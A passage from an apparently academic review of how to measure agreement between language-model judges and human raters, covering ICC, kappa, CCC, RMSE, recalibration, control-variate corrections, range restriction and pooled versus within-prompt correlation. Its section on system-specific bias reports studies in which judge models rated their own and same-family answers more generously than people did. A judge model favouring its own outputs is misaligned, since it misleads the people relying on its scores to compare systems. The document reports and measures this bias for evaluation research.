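Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the ICC for absolute agreement to find which rating scale brings model and human scores closest together. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The table compares the average student score with the average model score. The error is the mean absolute error as a share of the scale.

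| Scale | ICC | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale by both measures. But with 150 items, an ICC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the lead over 0–100 is too small to rely on. Individually, three models agreed best with people on 0–5, two agreed best on 0–100, and Llama tied.

The dip on 0–10 is larger, but it may reflect a few of the students more than the scale. The six men's ICC with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, while the six women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men, but not the women, also agreed less with one another on 0–10 than on the other scales. In a group of six, one or two people using the scale unusually could have this effect.

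The ICC and the error can diverge widely on single benchmarks. On the 0–5 scale, the models had both their smallest error (0.085) and their lowest ICC (0.517) on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. On SummEval, which is about summaries, and STS-B, which is about sentence similarity, the errors were almost equal at 0.100 and 0.102, but the ICCs were 0.582 and 0.905. An error of a given size lowers the ICC more when the ratings vary less, so a low ICC can come from a poor judge or from items of similar quality. Li, Zhao and colleagues prefer the ICC to r, but they recommend reporting the error with it.

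### Rare categories

Kappa has a related weakness, which is that it depends on how common each category is. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good answers as good and 90% of bad answers as bad. On a set with 50 of each, it gives these verdicts:

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| People: good | 45 | 5 |
| People: bad | 5 | 45 |

On a set with 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, it gives these:

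| | Judge: good | Judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| People: good | 81 | 9 |
| People: bad | 1 | 9 |

The judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100 answers in each set, and its accuracy on each kind of answer is the same in both. Chance agreement is 0.50 in the first set and 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756 in the second, so kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59.

The fall reflects a real difference. In the second set, half of the answers the judge calls bad are actually good, compared with a tenth in the first, which matters to anyone who deletes whatever the judge calls bad. But if kappa is 0.59 in one study and 0.80 in another, the judge with the higher kappa is not necessarily better.

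Kappa can also rise when raters differ more in how often they use a category. Di Eugenio and Glass, in *Kappa*, give two tables. In each, two people label 150 uses of the word "okay" and agree on 125. They use the label "accept" 95 and 70 times in the first table, and 85 and 80 times in the second. Kappa is 0.67 for the first pair, who differ more, and 0.66 for the second.

Experts on health measurement have doubts about kappa for similar reasons. For *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, a panel voted on which statistics to prefer when checking whether raters agree. Only 56% backed kappa for yes/no scores and similar categories, and 67% backed weighted kappa for ordered ones. The panelists also recommended publishing how often each rater used each category.

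### One score, different faults

Judges C and D both have a CCC of 0.80, although C's RMSE is twice D's. When the correlation is perfect and there is no offset, the CCC depends only on the ratio of the two spreads, and doubling the spread has the same effect as halving it. The CCC also stays the same if the judge's ratings and the human ratings are swapped. That makes sense for two raters of equal standing, but less sense when one set of ratings is the standard.

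The judge with ratings of 3, 5, 4, 7 and 6 also has a CCC of 0.80, but its only fault is putting two pairs of items in the wrong order. These three judges suit different uses. C was the one that passed the right items at a pass mark of 6, while D's ratings are the closest to the human ones. C, D and even judge A, whose CCC is only 0.50, would be better than the third judge for ranking the items.

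### Choosing among judges

The usual reply is that people who have to choose need one number. Two measures can produce different winners, as they did for the strict and lenient prompts in Sapkota and Murshed's exam study, and somebody then has to decide which measure counts. Competitions face this problem every year. Pandit and Schuller describe how the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenges, in which programs estimate people's emotions from recordings, switched from RMSE to the CCC for picking the winner. Warrens (2014) makes a similar point about kappa, noting that separate figures for each category are more informative but that many researchers want only one overall number.

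This is a fair reply for competitions, where the CCC is a better choice than r or RMSE alone because an entry cannot win by guessing the average or ignoring the scale. But any single number depends on how heavily an offset is weighted relative to a mistake in the order, and the CCC's formula sets that weight without regard to what the ratings are for. A school that knows its pass mark can instead count wrong passes and wrong fails, and a researcher who only wants the best of several answers can use a ranking error.

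The studies that use these coefficients on language models do not rely on them alone either. Tchuindjo and Khattab add NMSE, Han and colleagues first screen by Pearson's r, and Li, Zhao and colleagues add absolute error.

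## Whether a judge's bias can be corrected afterwards

The judge that rated every essay one point too high passed 24 essays that should have failed, but subtracting one point from its ratings would correct all 24 decisions. If such corrections are easy to make, a judge's offset and spread hardly matter, and r is nearly all a researcher needs to know. RMSE also matters if corrections are difficult or unreliable, because users are then left with the errors.

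### The best straight line

Recalibration means adjusting a judge's ratings by a formula fitted to human ratings. The simplest formula is the straight line with the lowest squared error:

$$j'_i = \bar h + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_j}\,(j_i-\bar j)$$

The new ratings $j'_i$ have no offset. If r is positive, they have a spread of $r\,s_h$ and the same correlation with the human ratings as before. This gives them the lowest RMSE possible for that r, $s_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Because the human spread $s_h$ is the same for every judge tested on the same items, ranking judges with a positive r by RMSE after recalibration gives the same order as ranking them by r. The only information the RMSE adds is the size of the error in points on the rating scale.

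Recalibration cuts the RMSE of judges A, C and D to zero. The judge that rated the five items 3, 5, 4, 7 and 6 improves only from 0.89 to 0.85, because it ranks some items in the wrong order. For judge B, whose r is −0.22, the best-fitting line slopes downwards and reverses the ratings. Its RMSE falls from 1.67 to 1.38, barely below the constant baseline's 1.41.

A linear correction also helps some real judges much more than others. It would reduce GPT-4o-mini's RMSE on the 30 moral scenarios from 1.00 to about 0.4. For LLaMA-3-8B in Tiwari's study, low correlation is a much more serious problem than overly high ratings. The correction would remove the model's entire 23-point offset, but with an r of 0.275, its RMSE would still be 96% of the constant baseline's.

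If a judge's ratings have an r of 0.5 with human ratings, recalibration leaves them with half the spread of the human ratings. Stretching them to the full spread would raise their RMSE to that of the constant baseline. For such a judge, no linear correction gives both the smallest error and a realistic number of very high and very low ratings.

### The video-quality protocol

When engineers test programs that predict viewers' ratings of video, they recalibrate the programs' scores as part of the test. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, set out the procedure in *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004). Engineers first fit a curve that converts the program's scores to the viewers' scale, then compute the RMSE. The ITU reasons that an offset, or any similar systematic difference,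 gives no useful information about which video looks better. It allows curves because straight lines had often fitted badly at the ends of the scale.

ITU's current recommendation, *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (2020), covers both RMSE and the Pearson correlation, and compares straight-line with cubic fits. *A ParaBoost Stereoscopic Image Quality Assessment (PBSIQA) System* (2016), which tests software for rating 3D images, followed an earlier edition. The paper fits an S-shaped curve that compensates for offsets and other shifts without changing the order of the images.

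This makes sense for programs that score in their own units, such as decibels, rather than on the viewers' rating scale. It makes less sense for a language model given the human raters' rubric, because the fitted curve can hide the model's mistakes in applying that rubric.

Sometimes correction removes little of the error. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) compares speech-quality ratings from people recruited online with ratings from a laboratory, for 50 kinds of degraded telephone sound. The correlation was 0.954, and a straight-line fit lowered the RMSE only from 0.237 to 0.214, so differences in offset and spread caused less than a fifth of the squared error.

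*VEFX-Bench* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same practice to language-model judges. It tested 11 judges on 849 edited videos, which people had rated from 1 to 4 on three qualities. Seven judges were general-purpose models, and four were reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. Before computing r and RMSE, Gao and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers to each judge's scores, using the test videos themselves. The table shows six of the judges on the overall score, with the spread of human ratings implied by their r and RMSE.

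| Judge | r | RMSE | RMSE ÷ √(1 − r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEFX-Reward-32B | 0.790 | 0.475 | 0.775 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.768 | 0.510 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.726 | 0.546 | 0.794 |
| EditReward | 0.580 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.478 | 0.697 | 0.794 |
| VE-Bench | 0.238 | 0.752 | 0.774 |

The last column is nearly constant, as the formula predicts. The small gap between 0.77 and 0.79 separates the reward models from the general-purpose ones, probably because the two groups were scored on slightly different sets of videos. All 11 judges have the same rank on both measures, but the second measure follows from the first, so the matching ranks are not independent evidence of which judge is best.

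Gao and colleagues then used VEFX-Reward-32B to rate ten video-editing systems on the same 1-to-4 scale. Kling o3 omni scored highest, averaging 3.22 across the three qualities. These ratings are the model's raw scores, so the RMSE of 0.475, which was calculated after fitting a curve, does not apply to them. People might have given Kling's videos an average of 3.2 or 2.7.

Fitting can also hide the fact that a judge ranks items backwards. EditReward's scores for the videos' visual quality had a Spearman correlation of −0.21 with the human ratings, so it tended to score worse-looking videos higher. After the fit, its Pearson correlation was +0.32, most likely because the fitted curve slopes downwards, like the best line for judge B.

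### From rated items to new ones

A line fitted to a set of items fits those items better than it will fit others. A line fitted to two items passes exactly through both, so the RMSE is zero even for a useless judge. With 20 items, the RMSE is about 10% lower than it would be on new items of the same kind. ITU partly corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared errors by the number of items minus the number of fitted values, instead of by the number of items. *VEFX-Bench* fits four values to 849 videos, so the effect there is under 1%.

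A bigger risk is that the new items differ in kind from those used to fit the line. A line fitted to the 30 original moral scenarios would have corrected most of GPT-4o-mini's exaggeration. But on the reworded scenario about shaving an old man's beard, which people rated 0.48, the line would have changed the model's rating of −3.82 to one still below −2. A researcher who fits a line to one set of items therefore needs to test it on another set that resembles the items the judge will rate later.

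When the items are similar, a few human ratings can be enough to correct a judge's offset. The standard error of the estimated offset is the standard deviation of the differences between model and human ratings, divided by the square root of the number of labels (human ratings collected for the correction). The models in Kolling and colleagues' study rated word properties 1.04 points too low. With 20 labels, the standard error would have been 0.27 points, small enough for a correction to remove most of the offset. GPT-4o-mini's offset on the moral scenarios was only −0.15, and its standard error with 20 labels would be 0.22, so correcting it would on average make the ratings slightly worse.

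Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested corrections fitted to between 20 and 320 human labels. They used six judges and two datasets. One contains 2,780 answers that people rated on a five-level scale, and the other contains people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, from which they took 5,000 questions. Their method converts the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating into one underlying score, then fits the relation between that score and the human ratings.

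On held-out data from both collections, the corrected judges predicted the human rating correctly more often than the raw ones, and their probabilities were more accurate. Putting human-rated examples into the judge's prompt, which resembles the method Cooper and colleagues suggest for new critiques, worked less well.

Most of the correction's improvement came from adjusting the scale, but some of the disagreement between judges and people depended on features of the answer. The judges rated longer answers lower than people did and answers with bold text higher. In the chatbot comparisons, they also gave less credit for creativity. Researchers usually report the opposite for length, and Maia Polo and colleagues think their result differs because they compared individual answers instead of whole systems. A correction that uses the same line for every answer cannot remove these preferences.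 A researcher can add features such as length or formatting to the formula, but has to think of the right ones first, and leaving out an important one can make the results misleading.

### Correcting an average

Often only the average rating matters, as when a company wants to know how good its chatbot's replies are overall. Suppose a judge rates 10,000 replies, with an average of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 7.17 to 7.23. But if the judge's ratings are one point too high on average, people would have given the replies an average of about 6.2. Rating a million replies would narrow the interval, but the judge's average would still be about one point too high.

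Human ratings of a small random sample fix this. Say people rate 100 of the replies and give them an average of 6.0, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 7.0. The corrected estimate is

$$\bar h_n + b\,(\bar j_N-\bar j_n)$$

where *n* is the 100 replies that people rated and *N* is all 10,000. The judge's offset cancels, because it is in both of the judge's averages. The number *b* controls how far the estimate moves when the judge rates the full set higher than the sample. If r is 0.7 and the judge's spread equals the human one, the best *b* is 0.7, and the estimate is 6.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 6.14.

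Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, call this method control variates, a name from the theory of simulation. Prediction-powered inference, a more general method from 2023, leads to the same kind of estimate for an average. The uncertainty depends on how much $h_i - b\,j_i$ varies from reply to reply:

$$\text{variance of }(h-b\,j) = s_h^2+b^2s_j^2-2\,b\,r\,s_j s_h$$

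This is lowest when $b = r\,s_h/s_j$, the slope of the recalibration line, and the lowest value is $s_h^2(1-r^2)$. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

$$\frac{s_h^2(1-r^2)}{n}+\frac{r^2 s_h^2}{N}$$

With 10,000 judged replies, the second part is negligible. In the example, the standard error is 0.11, compared with 0.15 for the 100 human ratings alone. If the judge had rated only the same 100 replies, *N* would equal *n*, and its ratings would have added nothing.

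The formula doesn't include the judge's offset or spread, so a judge that is five points too generous is as useful for this purpose as one with no offset and the same r. This is the best argument for caring only about correlation. An r of 0.5 is equivalent to having a third more human labels, an r of 0.7 to having about twice as many, and an r of 0.9 to having about five times as many.

The savings so far have been modest. Chaganty and colleagues used automatic scores that predate language-model judges, such as counts of the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and saved 7% to 13% of the cost of human ratings. Noise in the human ratings also limited the savings, because the researchers would have had to estimate the offset from those ratings even if the automatic score had followed people's true average opinion perfectly.

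Language-model judges have done somewhat better. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimates how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. The share of human labels saved equals r², so researchers can predict it from a small pilot. The best saving was 12.2% with a ready-made judge and 24.8% with one trained further on human choices. These savings imply correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.50.

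For verdicts of right or wrong, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction from medical testing. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half of a system's answers are right, the judge accepts 60% (45% correctly and 15% wrongly). If 90% are right, it accepts 84%. So it overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones, and the two scores agree only at 75%. The correction works backwards from the judge's score:

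$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share accepted}-\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}{\text{share of right answers accepted}-\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

This correction can need a lot of labels. If the judge has marked a very large number of answers from the system that gets half of them right, a 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide takes about 640 labels by Lee and colleagues' formula, divided equally between right and wrong answers. The same interval would take about 384 labels using people alone, and about 240 using control variates. The advantage of the medical correction is that the judge's two error rates might also hold for other systems, in which case the same labels could be used for all of them.

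### A different bias for each system

One correction can't fit every system if the judge is more generous to some than to others.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, and models from the same company, shared more of their mistakes.

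Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model is right on 50 of those 80. Both get the other 20 wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as right. The weaker model scores 62 instead of 50. A stronger model is right on 90, including all of the judge's 80. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the 10 it misses, it scores 80 plus 6, or 86. The measured gap between the two models is then 24 points, while the true gap is 40.

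Using several judges may not help much, because their errors overlap. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from noise in the human ratings, which counts as an error by both models. Still, Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pair of judge and judged model separately.

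A judge may also favor its own answers. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models from 2023 and 2024 answer 596 prompts, then rate each other's answers and their own. People rated the same answers. The researchers modeled each judge's ratings as a linear function of the human ratings, plus one fixed amount for the judge's own answers and another for answers from its model family. This separates favoritism from a tendency to rate all answers generously, and from the possibility that the judge's answers really are better.

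GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both rated their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were small, but the favoritism was about as large as the gap between the best systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.

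A judge's favoritism toward one system would hardly change a pooled correlation. If the judge's ratings have a spread of 0.1 and an r of 0.5 with human ratings, adding 0.02 to the ratings of one system out of nine lowers r to about 0.499. RMSE would hardly change either, yet the added 0.02 could decide which system wins. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated favoritism from the ratings, but warn that the estimate could be wrong if judges and people differ in other preferences, such as how long an answer should be.

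*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers use one correction for two systems. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Fiedler measured the judges by Youden's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

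| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Lee and colleagues' recommended correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the systems. One comparison with a shared correction ranked the wrong system higher, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could also be less accurate than the judge's raw scores.

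Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing a correction, but this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. Control variates avoid the problem because each system has its own human-rated sample, but the number of human ratings needed grows with the number of systems. For example, two chatbots might have true averages 0.2 points apart, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in the human ratings and a judge whose r is 0.7 for both. To get a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 points on the difference, people would have to rate about 220 replies from each chatbot, compared with about 430 without the judge.

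## How the choice of test items changes the result

The number of human ratings needed to compare two chatbots depends on the judge's r. But both r and RMSE depend on which items the judge rates, so adding or removing items can change either one a great deal, even with the same judge.

### The range of quality

Suppose a judge's rating is always the human rating plus a random error. The errors average zero, have a spread of 1 point and are unrelated to the quality of the item. The judge's RMSE is then 1 on any large set of items, but its correlation is

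$$r = \frac{s_h}{\sqrt{s_h^2+1}}$$

| Spread of human ratings | r | RMSE | RMSE of the constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the test items are similar in quality, the same errors are larger relative to the differences between items, so r falls, as the ICC does. Statisticians call this range restriction. The judge's RMSE does not change, but the RMSE of a constant baseline, which gives every item the same rating, falls from twice the judge's to half of it.

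A reader who knows the human spread in two studies can allow for the difference. If *u* is the spread in the new study divided by the spread in the old one, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If two studies differ only in their test items, and the human ratings in the second have half the standard deviation of those in the first, a Pearson correlation of 0.70 in the first study falls to 0.44 in the second. This assumes that the language model's ratings follow the same straight line against the human ratings in both studies, with the same scatter around it.

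RMSE can also depend on the spread of the human ratings. Judge C, which doubles every item's distance from 5, has an RMSE of 2 on a set whose human ratings have a mean of 5 and a spread of 2. If the spread is 0.5, its RMSE is 0.5. Its r is 1 in both cases. The mix of items can also matter, since a judge that overrates only weak items will have a larger RMSE on a set with disproportionately many of them, such as LMCA.

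Published correlations for the same judge vary widely between sets of items. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.82 across the datasets with graded scores. For English–German translations, it was 0.63 on a 2020 set and 0.22 on a 2023 set, and the other five models in the main results also had lower correlations on the newer set. One possible reason is that translation programs had improved, leaving smaller differences in quality to detect, but the two sets may also differ in other ways.

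A narrow range of scores and a small number of items can together make r almost meaningless. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compared GPT-4o's marking with human marking of models' answers to Japanese school examinations. The Japanese language test had only four open-ended questions, and nearly all the models scored around 25% by the human marking. The correlation across models was about zero, and −0.60 without the open-weight models. Scores near the top of the scale cause the same problem. In part of the comparison in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the judge and the human raters both gave scores close to the maximum, which left little variation for a rank correlation to measure.

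### An error that needs a spread beside it

Range matters just as much when a reader has only the size of the error. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a test in which language models forecast real events. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the reasoning behind the forecasts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as the use of sources. To check Claude's ratings, people rated 170 of the same pieces of reasoning without seeing its scores. The average difference was 0.42 points, and more than 94% of the human ratings were within one point of Claude's.

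Whether these differences are strikingly low for a five-point scale, as Yang and colleagues say, depends on how much the human ratings vary. If the ratings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the constant baseline would have an average error of 0.80, about twice the judge's. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the baseline's error would be 0.40, slightly lower than the judge's. The 94% also depends on how the human ratings are distributed, since a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of every human rating of 3, 4 or 5.

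The paper does not clearly report the spread of the human ratings, and it gives no correlation in its account of the check. It lists a variance between 0.27 and 0.36 beside each average difference, but it is unclear whether this is the variance of the differences or of the ratings. The main text calls a figure of about 0.3 a standard deviation. If the listed figures are variances of the human ratings, those ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.55, and the judge did about as well as the baseline. The figures more likely describe the differences, in which case the spread of the human ratings is unknown.

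The judge's average error was 0.43 both for the use of sources and for how well a model combined its evidence. Across 11 models and settings, its average scores ranged only from 2.97 to 3.71 for sources, but from 2.29 to 4.14 for combining evidence. If human ratings varied in a similar way, the same error is better evidence of the judge's skill in rating the second quality.

### One extreme item

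People rate five answers 6, 6, 7, 7 and 1, and a judge rates them 6, 7, 6, 7 and 1. On the first four answers, r is 0 because the judge gives one 6 and one 7 in each pair that people rated equally. Including the fifth answer raises r to 0.96, while RMSE only falls from 0.71 to 0.63. If the judge had rated the fifth answer 10 and the others the same, r would have been −0.93.

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem before language-model judges existed. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for metrics, which are programs that score translations, and from 2014 it ranked them by their Pearson correlation with human scores. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 results. Of the 22 English–German translation systems, two had human scores far from the rest.

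| Metric | r, all 22 systems | r, without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 correctly gave the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to the human scores. For English–Russian, it gave a poor system a very high score. Its r was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it.

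To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues take the distance between each system's human score and the median human score, then divide it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They discard systems for which the result is above 2.5. (The answer rated 1 in the example gets 3.4.) They ignore the metric's scores at this step because a system that people and the metric rate very differently may be evidence of a real fault in the metric. For the same reason, they advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

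WMT has since dropped Pearson's r. From 2021 to 2023 it used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human scores rank in the same order. Since 2024 it has used soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how certain each pair's order is under the human scores and under the metric, so a metric loses little for reversing two systems that people could hardly separate. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), which introduced the measure, found it more stable than pairwise accuracy when there were fewer systems or human ratings. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) still uses it as its main measure.

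Easy items can also raise a language-model judge's correlation with reference scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Each prompt had four ordinary answers and one from a model told to be unhelpful. The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg does not say that people gave them. On the ordinary answers r was 0.47. Including the bad ones raised it to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the ordinary answers. Whether the bad answers belong in the test depends on whether the judge will have to score such answers in use.

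### Several answers to the same question

Test sets often contain several answers to each question, and researchers usually pool all the answers before computing r. The result then depends both on how well the model's ratings distinguish questions that get good answers on average from those that don't, and on how well they distinguish better from worse answers to the same question. In the table, two judges rate four answers to each of three questions.

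| Question | Human ratings | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| Pooled r | | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| r within each question | | 0 | 1 |
| RMSE | | 0.71 | 1.63 |

Judge P has a much higher pooled r and a much lower RMSE. But if a company generates four answers to each question and shows the user the highest-rated one, using judge P's ratings is no better than picking at random, while using judge Q's always selects one of the best answers. Judge Q would be useless, however, for finding out which questions the chatbot handles badly.

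The pooled correlation splits exactly into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_j B_h} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_j W_h}$$

Here $B_j$ and $B_h$ are the shares of variance in the judge's and the human ratings that lie between question averages, and $W_j$ and $W_h$ are the shares that lie within questions. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the judge's and the human question averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between their ratings after subtracting each question's average from the ratings of its answers.

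In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores within prompts was 0.27. By the formula, agreement about which answer to a prompt is better contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47.

Landesberg then measured how well the judge chose the best of four answers. GPT-5 achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would bring, a measure called recovery. It picked the best answer for 32% of the prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts.

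| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the pooled correlation for every judge. The pooled correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. So in this sample pooled r was useful for choosing a judge, but it gave little indication of how much that judge would help. In a small trial with 24 prompts, where one model wrote all the answers, a judge with a pooled r of 0.70 had a recovery of only 2%.

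A weak judge may still be worth using if answers are easy to generate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used two mid-sized models to pick the best of several answers. The average score rose by 7.8 points over taking a single answer when the judge chose among four answers, and by 17.2 when it chose among 40. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the scores. It is a larger model from the same family as one of the judges, so part of the gain may reflect similarities in how the two models rate answers.

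WMT compares translations only with other translations of the same text, which avoids pooling scores across texts. It also includes a decoy metric that predicts a translation's score from the original text alone. The decoy cannot tell a good translation of a text from a bad one, but it could still get a high pooled correlation by predicting which texts are hard to translate. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the decoy ranked near the bottom for single translations.

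### Single answers and whole systems

Thakur and colleagues' crude text-matching rule ranked models well because many of its mistakes on single answers cancelled out. Simple arithmetic gives the size of this effect. Take the judge with errors of 1 point, whose r was 0.45 on answers with a spread of 0.5. Suppose it rates 100 answers from each of many systems, and the systems' true averages have a spread of 0.2. The error in each average is about 1/√100 = 0.1 points, so the correlation between the judge's averages and the true ones is

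$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2}} = 0.89$$

Averaging does not remove a bias for or against a particular system, however.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of language-model judges rated 300 samples of models' behaviour on five traits. Across single samples, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Across the 25 models' averages, the correlation for guardedness was 0.78. The researchers had chosen the samples to cover a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation. When they used the judges' averages from all 2,500 samples instead, the correlation for guardedness fell to 0.63.

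A judge can also be among the best at scoring whole systems but mediocre at scoring single translations. In the 2025 WMT competition, GPT-4.1 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems, 0.849, averaged over 14 language pairs. YiSi-1, a metric from 2019, scored 0.791. But YiSi-1 scored highest at ordering translations of the same text, with 0.558 against GPT-4.1's 0.489. Claude 4 was second on systems and far down the list on single translations, at 0.352. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and have no full explanation. The 2025 texts were longer and harder than those in earlier years. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) again announced separate results for the two levels.

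The correlation that a paper reports may have been calculated in any of several ways. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes pooling all the ratings into one correlation, averaging the correlations within each input, and averaging the correlations within each system. The choice among these methods changed the ranking of metrics more than the choice between coefficients such as Pearson's and Spearman's did.

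### Curves and ties

Pearson's r understates agreement when the relation is curved. Suppose people rate five answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a judge scores them 20, 80, 85, 88 and 90 out of 100. The judge puts the answers in the same order as people do, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but r is 0.79. Without the lowest-rated answer, the other four points lie almost on a straight line and r is 0.98.

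A researcher can make the relation more linear by fitting a curve, as engineers do for video quality, but this does not make the judge better at choosing. Landesberg fitted curves that never reverse the order of two scores, which raised the judges' pooled r by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

A judge can give many answers the same score and still have a high Pearson correlation (r) with human ratings. Suppose people rate ten answers from 1 to 10, one at each level, and a judge gives the lower five a 0 and the upper five a 1. Its r is 0.87, but it gives both answers the same score in 20 of the 45 possible pairs. Anyone who uses it to find the best answer has to pick at random among the top five, and will get an answer with a human rating of 8 on average.

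In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones. It gave both answers to a prompt the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. When Landesberg asked it which of two answers was better, it picked the right one in 78.5% of the pairs that its scores had tied and the reference scores had not. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, direct comparison raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 very easy pairs inflated both figures. But in a stricter test that used four answers per prompt and accounted for the computation used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring.

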